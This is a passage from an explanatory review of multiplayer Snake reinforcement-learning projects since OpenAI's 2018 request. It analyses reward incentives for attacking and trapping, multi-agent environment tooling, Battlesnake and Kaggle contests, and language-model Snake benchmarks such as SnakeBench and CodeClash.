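so p must be below 30/130, or about 0.23. In *gym-snake*, a fruit is worth 1 and death costs 1, so the limit is 0.5. Francis's snakes should therefore have been more timid than snakes trained in *gym-snake*. This might be why one of the two snakes kept approaching fruit without eating it.

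Later rewards change the answer, though. Let F be the reward for a fruit, D the penalty for death, and V the total reward for the fruit that the snake can still expect to eat if it survives. Under OpenAI's rules, every snake eventually pays D. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, a snake that stays away expects V − D, and one that goes for the fruit expects (1 − p)(F + V) − D. The penalty cancels, and the risk is worth taking if

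p < F/(F + V)

Under both Francis's rewards and *gym-snake*'s, a snake that expects to eat ten more fruit should accept a risk of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it would miss that food if it died.

The answer depends on how strongly the snake discounts later rewards. The example settings in sds-dubois's code use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward 20 turns away counts for 12% of its value. With that setting, the short-sighted calculation is a decent guide, and the size of the death penalty matters. A study of whether snakes become aggressive on their own therefore needs to report the discount factor along with the rewards.

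A builder can also reward killing directly. kc-ml2's *Marlenv* (2021) is a Snake environment with separate, adjustable rewards for eating, killing, dying, surviving each turn and being the last one alive. Ma and colleagues built on it, giving 20 points for a capture and subtracting 1 for a crash. In the short term, an attack that captures a rival with probability q and kills the attacker with probability p gains points on average whenever 20q > p, so an attacker could die 19 times for every capture and still come out ahead.

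Francis didn't reward killing directly, but a snake could gain from a kill by eating the fruit that the dead snake turned into. If every cell of a ten-cell rival became a fruit and the killer ate them all, the kill would be worth 300 points. Attacking would then gain points overall if it led to more than one kill for every three times the attacker died. Francis didn't say how many fruit a dead snake left behind, and other snakes could eat some of them, so 300 points is an upper estimate for a rival of that length.

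### Did the snakes attack, trap or gang up?

OpenAI first asked whether the snakes competently pursue food and avoid each other. Francis's two snakes trained with the curriculum apparently did, and Cobbe's did so less reliably. In a later student project not written for the request, Obukhov (2024) trained snakes with PPO in a zero-sum game, repeatedly choosing the better model and training it against itself. Obukhov reported that the snakes learned avoidance strategies, and didn't mention attacks or traps. Zero-sum rewards give a snake a reason to hurt its rival, so this result suggests that an incentive to attack may not be enough to produce noticeable attacks.

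The evidence for attacking is weak. Cobbe reported it only in general terms. Francis described the snake that didn't eat as lying in wait for its rival, but it may have learned to approach fruit and to turn away when another snake was near. It might also have been badly trained, since the behavior appeared only in the run without the curriculum. Removing the rival would test Francis's explanation. If the snake still didn't eat, the explanation would be wrong.

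The curling snakes are the best evidence of trapping. A snake seven cells long can cover all four sides of a fruit, and Francis's snakes soon grew that long. Their curling killed rivals, which turned into food nearby, and this may be why curling helped the snakes.

But it could also be a by-product of guarding food or of playing safe. A snake that circles in a small loop rarely hits anything, and with a penalty of 100 for death and no hunger rule, staying in the loop is fairly attractive. The victims knew where the fruit was but saw only the obstacles right next to their heads, which would explain why they steered into a coil that a snake with a full view of the board would have avoided.

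Guarding fruit earned no points by itself, so a snake that never ate the fruit it guarded must have benefited in another way, either by staying safe or by killing rivals. Francis could have tested which it was by retraining the snakes in a version where dead snakes don't turn into fruit. If they then stopped curling, the extra food was probably why they had done it. Another test is to check whether the last surviving snake still curls with no rivals left to trap. The curling works as a trap, but we don't yet know whether the snakes learned it for that reason.

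Nobody has shown that snakes gang up. Cobbe's environment held only two snakes, and Kim didn't report the three-snake results. Two of Francis's four snakes curled around fruit, but Francis didn't say they worked together, and each could have learned this alone. Ma and colleagues rewarded only one snake for each capture and didn't test whether others had helped corner the victim.

A test for ganging up would need at least three snakes and a count of how often two of them together block a third's escape routes. The experimenter could then replace one of the pair with an equally strong snake from a different training run. If joint blocking became much rarer, this would suggest the original pair had learned to cooperate.

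The projects written for the request also lack more basic checks. Neither Cobbe nor Francis reported repeating an experiment from different random starting points, so the roles Francis saw may have arisen by chance in one run. Nobody tested snakes from different projects against each other or against the same fixed opponents. None of the projects compared ways of choosing past opponents in a game with several snakes, although OpenAI had specifically asked which works best.

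## How have multiplayer Snake and other multi-agent game environments developed since?

Some of the early builders' problems were practical. The builders adapted Gym in different ways, training two snakes took Cobbe ten hours, and hardly anyone had outside opponents to test against. Later tools and contests have dealt with many of these problems, although few of their makers seem to have had Slitherin' in mind.

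### An interface for several agents

People usually fit several agents into Gym's single-agent loop by turning the action, observation, reward and end-of-game flag into lists with one entry per agent. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) presented a library meant to do for multi-agent RL what Gym had done for single agents, and explained why lists are awkward. When a snake dies, the lists may shrink mid-game, and the learning code has to handle that. In a turn-based game such as chess, the player who isn't moving has to send a dummy move.

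The order of moves causes subtler problems. Agents may submit their moves together, but the computer usually carries them out one at a time. Suppose snake 2 steps into the cell that snake 1's tail is about to leave, and the program checks for collisions after each snake's move. Snake 2 lives if snake 1 has already moved and dies if it hasn't. Two copies of the same policy would then get different results because of their order in a list. Terry and colleagues found a bug of this kind that had gone unnoticed for years in a public version of *Cleanup*, a game in which agents clean a river with beams. The first agent's beam cleared a tile that would otherwise have blocked the second agent's beam.

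PettingZoo treats a game as a cycle of turns. The environment picks the next agent, which receives its observation and any reward earned since its last turn, then acts. Dead agents drop out of the cycle. Taking turns suits chess. For Snake, the environment can store each move and update the board once every living snake has chosen, so that no snake sees the others' moves before choosing its own. PettingZoo also offers a parallel interface that takes all the moves at once, which is more natural for Snake.

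Looking at a game one move at a time can also show where a reward comes from. In *Pursuit*, eight agents try to surround moving targets. The targets move again before the program checks for captures, so an agent could make the right move and earn nothing. When Terry and colleagues removed this random part of the reward, agents trained with PPO earned 16% more on average, and those trained with another algorithm earned 22% more.

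Gym is now obsolete. According to *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025), an independent group took over its maintenance in 2021 and moved to a successor, Gymnasium, in 2022. Gymnasium still has no built-in support for multiple agents.

### Faster games

Self-play mostly needs practice, and oscarknagg's *wurm*, a Snake environment inspired by slither.io, provides more of it by running hundreds of games in parallel. It is vectorised, meaning it stores many boards in one large array and applies each rule to all of them at once, which graphics cards do well. In the single-snake example, 512 games on 9 by 9 boards supply 10 million steps in about four minutes, or roughly 42,000 steps a second, on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017. The snake reaches an average length of 10, so it has learned to eat but is far from filling the board. *wurm* also has a multiplayer mode, but oscarknagg described its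 results only as preliminary.

PufferLib, a collection of environments and training tools, runs Snake at a much larger scale. Suarez's paper lists 12 environments written in C, including a Snake game for multi-agent research, and each can run more than a million steps a second on one processor core. An example in PufferLib's documentation puts 256 snakes on each of 16 boards, or 4,096 snakes in total, and runs at about 10 million steps a second. Each board measures 640 by 360 cells, which surely meets OpenAI's request for a "reasonably large" one.

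Training is slower than simulation because the network has to choose the moves and learn from them. Suarez reported 300,000 to 1.2 million steps a second on one graphics card, and PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* raised the maximum to 4 million on a newer card. At a million steps a second, the 260 billion steps used to train the best Generals.io agent would take three days. A hobbyist can now run experiments that were too large for the people who first took up Slitherin'. Suarez gave the training speed but didn't report whether the snakes trap each other.

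Not every ready-made Snake environment is multiplayer. Hugging Face's *Snake Environment* describes a version of Marlenv, the game with adjustable rewards for kills and survival, built for OpenEnv. OpenEnv runs environments as small servers that training programs connect to. This version has only one snake, so its kill count is always zero, although the description calls the game multi-agent. Training against rival snakes requires Marlenv itself.

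### Emergent behaviour in other games

Researchers meanwhile studied Slitherin's question about agents' behaviour in other games. *Pommerman* (2018), which Chung and colleagues describe as similar to Nintendo's *Bomberman*, had an online leaderboard where researchers could enter agents against each other, with up to four in a game. *Neural MMO* (2019) had larger populations, which pushed agents to explore. When each group of agents had its own shared policy, the groups settled into different niches. Francis's snakes may have split into roles for a similar reason, if they had separate policies. OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment added objects that agents could use. Hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, seekers learned to climb over using ramps, and hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach beforehand. OpenAI hadn't rewarded any of these tricks directly, so this is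 a much clearer case of emergent strategy than anything from the Snake projects. The agents belonged to fixed teams, though, so they didn't have to discover that alliances are useful.

### Battlesnake and Hungry Geese

Battlesnake supplies the outside opponents that the early projects lacked. On its *Leaderboards*, programs from developers around the world play every day. The standard game has four snakes on an 11 by 11 board, and each program gets 500 milliseconds per move.

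Chung and colleagues used Battlesnake to test whether hand-written rules help reinforcement learning. They trained five snakes together with PPO, each with its own policy. One test concerned a fatal beginner's mistake, turning straight back into one's own neck. They compared an unaided snake with one that couldn't choose this move during training or play, one that lost points for it during training, and the same unaided snake with a safety check added only during play.

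In 30 games among all four, the last survivor got 4 points, the next 3, and so on. Each pair also played ten duels.

| Help with the fatal move | Average score with four snakes | Duels won, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13 |
| Blocked in training and play | 2.5 | 9 |
| Penalty in training | 2.9 | 17 |
| Safety check in play only | 2.3 | 21 |

Chung and colleagues concluded that hand-written rules help and that changing the reward works best, but their evidence is thin. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3, so only the gap between 2.2 and 2.9 looks like more than luck. They also entered only one trained snake per method, which may have been unusually good or bad for that method.

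Chung and colleagues considered the duels consistent with the larger games, but the rankings differ considerably. The snake with the safety check came third in the four-snake games and first in the duels. The duels also contain a cycle like rock-paper-scissors: the safety-check snake beat the penalty snake 9–1, the penalty snake beat the unaided snake 7–3, and the unaided snake beat the safety-check snake 6–4. Ten games per pairing are too few to be sure of the last two results, but a builder who tested a new snake against only one of these rivals could easily draw the wrong conclusion. None of the four faced the strongest Battlesnake programs, because the researchers wanted to demonstrate their tools rather than win.

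The data-science site Kaggle ran a multiplayer Snake contest called *Hungry Geese* from January to August 2021. Four snakes, called geese, competed to survive longest, with ties broken by length. *Kaggleシミュレーションコンペの動向* ("Trends in Kaggle simulation competitions"; nagiss, 2023) summarises the five best entries. The second-place entry learned by imitation, and the other four used RL. Four of the five entries combined learning with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The winner combined a large neural network with an MCTS player that evaluated positions using a simple linear formula.

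Learned agents don't win all such contests. nagiss notes that hand-written, rule-based programs of more than 11,000 and 5,000 lines won Kaggle's two spaceship contests. In those games a player commands fleets and has a vast number of options each turn. A goose has at most four moves, which makes learning and search much easier.

The third-placed team's method shows what a serious attempt involved. Maxwell (2021), in *Kaggle Hungry Geese*, describes a loop:

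1. Collect games by highly rated entries on the public leaderboard, and by the team's own agents playing with MCTS.
2. Train a network to imitate the moves in those games.
3. Improve it with RL, and add MCTS for actual play.
4. Play 224 matches against a standard set of agents, and drop any newcomer that wins 55% or less.
5. Let the survivors play each other, submit the best, and start again with fresh games.

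The public games kept the team's training up to date with rivals' play, which past copies of its own policy could not do. The standard agents gave the team a fixed benchmark, which Cobbe's two-snake experiment had lacked. The approach required a lot of rented hardware, including 12 graphics cards just to generate games.

### Snake with gravity

In 2026 the programming site CodinGame built its Winter Challenge around a Snake game for two players, each with up to four snakes. Snakes fall unless something supports them, and they die if they fall off the bottom of the board. CodinGame counted 8,247 registrations for the two-week contest. On the forum, players settled the earlier question about tails. According to *Winter Challenge 2026*, all snakes move before the program checks for collisions, so a cell that a tail has just left is safe.

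Programs had about 50 milliseconds per turn, and most of the players who described their methods on the forum used search. With eight snakes and three sensible moves each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 joint moves per turn and about 43 million ways to play two turns. The winner explained in the forum's collection of strategies, *Winter Challenge 2026*, that they avoided searching all these combinations by giving each snake its own search tree. All the snakes still move together in every simulated game, but each tree records only the results of one snake's moves.

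The winner also merged positions that had a snake's head in the same cell and facing the same way, unless one fell on an odd turn and the other on an even turn. Each tree then needed at most eight entries per cell. This is an approximation because it ignores the shape of the snake's body, but it let the program reuse results from one line of play in many others. The program looked up to 12 moves ahead and simulated around 50,000 turns in the 50 milliseconds it had for each decision, or at least 4,000 possible futures.

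Search suits these conditions because the rules are known exactly and a fast program can simulate them with very little computation. It also needs no training, which matters in a two-week contest. The player in 91st place in the top league trained a network by imitation and then with PPO. The network won 38% of its games against the player's best search program, but later versions got worse and the player ran out of time.

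But the short time limit doesn't rule out learning. One player reported a top-seven finish with PPO. The player in 17th place used a separate search tree for each snake and judged positions with a small network trained on self-play games. Running the network took very little of the available time. The winner of an earlier challenge, which used a different game, credits the win to a network trained by RL and backed by search (*reCurse's Codingame Winter Challenge 2024 Postmortem*, 2025).

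Many of the search programs predicted their opponents' moves poorly, a weakness that self-play is supposed to fix. One program that finished around 150th assumed that enemy snakes would keep going straight, and another treated them as frozen. The second program often died in tunnels because, according to its author, it failed to foresee that an enemy could close the exit. The player in 91st place thought that poor prediction of opponents had limited the program most, since searching 12 moves deep is of little use if the enemy makes a different move from the predicted one on move two.

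Snakes in this contest both attacked and cooperated. A player who watched the top matches saw snakes block enemies until the enemies disappeared, and saw one snake climb higher by riding on another. The player in 149th place got a massive improvement from planning the moves of nearby friendly snakes together. In each case, one program controlled both partners, and the partners shared a goal. The same is true of fixed teams, as in 3v3 Snake. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes that game among its competitive games. OpenAI's question about ganging up is harder because each snake in Slitherin' collects its own reward.

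### Language models as players and programmers

Large language models can play Snake without training on the game. In early 2025 ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine intelligence, ran *SnakeBench*, a set of about 2,800 one-on-one games among 50 models. Each turn, a model received the 10 by 10 board as text, the coordinates of the snakes and apples, the rules, and the reason it had given for its last move. It then chose a direction.

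OpenAI's o3-mini came first, with 155 wins, 21 losses and 21 ties, ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and together they won 78% of their games. Weaker models often misread the board and crashed within a few turns. Even o3-mini ate fewer than three apples per game on average. A snake that has eaten three apples is about four cells long, too short to encircle anything, so these games mostly tested whether a model could avoid crashing.

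ARC Prize treated SnakeBench as a toy prototype to help it design later benchmarks, starting with the third version of its ARC-AGI test. To make the game, ARC Prize asked the model o1-pro for a turn-based Snake game with any number of players, any board size and replays. That single prompt produced the first version, which needed few corrections. Building a multiplayer Snake game was the first part of OpenAI's 2018 request, and several people who took up the request got no further.

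*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had models write programs that play games, instead of choosing each move themselves. Battlesnake is one of six games in the benchmark. A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, every model gets up to 30 turns to edit its program, run tests and study the records of earlier games, and then the programs play each other. The models can't see each other's code, and they carry over nothing between rounds except what they have written in their own files.

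Each pair of models played ten Battlesnake tournaments. Yang and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Model | Battlesnake rating | Rating over all six games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1470 | 1389 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1369 | 1200 |
| o3 | 1357 | 1343 |
| GPT-5 | 1339 | 1360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1253 | 1223 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115 | 1125 |
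| Qwen3 Coder | 860 | 952 |
| Grok Code Fast | 833 | 1004 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a clear lead, but the order of the next three models may be due to chance. The overall ratings on the CodeClash leaderboard have margins of error of 16 to 20 points. The Battlesnake ratings come from a sixth as many tournaments, so their margins should be more like 40 to 50 points. The ratings also compare the models only with each other. Yang and colleagues tested models against ranked sets of human-written programs, but only in two other games, and no model reached the top.

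The models recovered poorly from defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to rethink a failed strategy. That may be right, but a model also loses more often to strong opponents and faces the same opponent in the next round, so some of the drop would appear even if losing had no effect on how well it played.

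CodeClash also includes tournaments with six models at once, in the programming game *Core War*. The winner changed from one round to the next 48% of the time, compared with 18% in two-player tournaments. The paper suggests that future work could use such contests to study coalitions, which would bring CodeClash closer to OpenAI's question about ganging up.

The newest models in these Snake results date from 2025. The version of *CodeClash* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still covers eight models, the same eight as the leaderboard. Newer models have competed in similar contests with other games. In LLM Skirmish, a February 2026 tournament in which models wrote programs for a real-time strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 games and GPT 5.2 won 68. Neither model is in the CodeClash table, so these results can't be converted into a Battlesnake rating.
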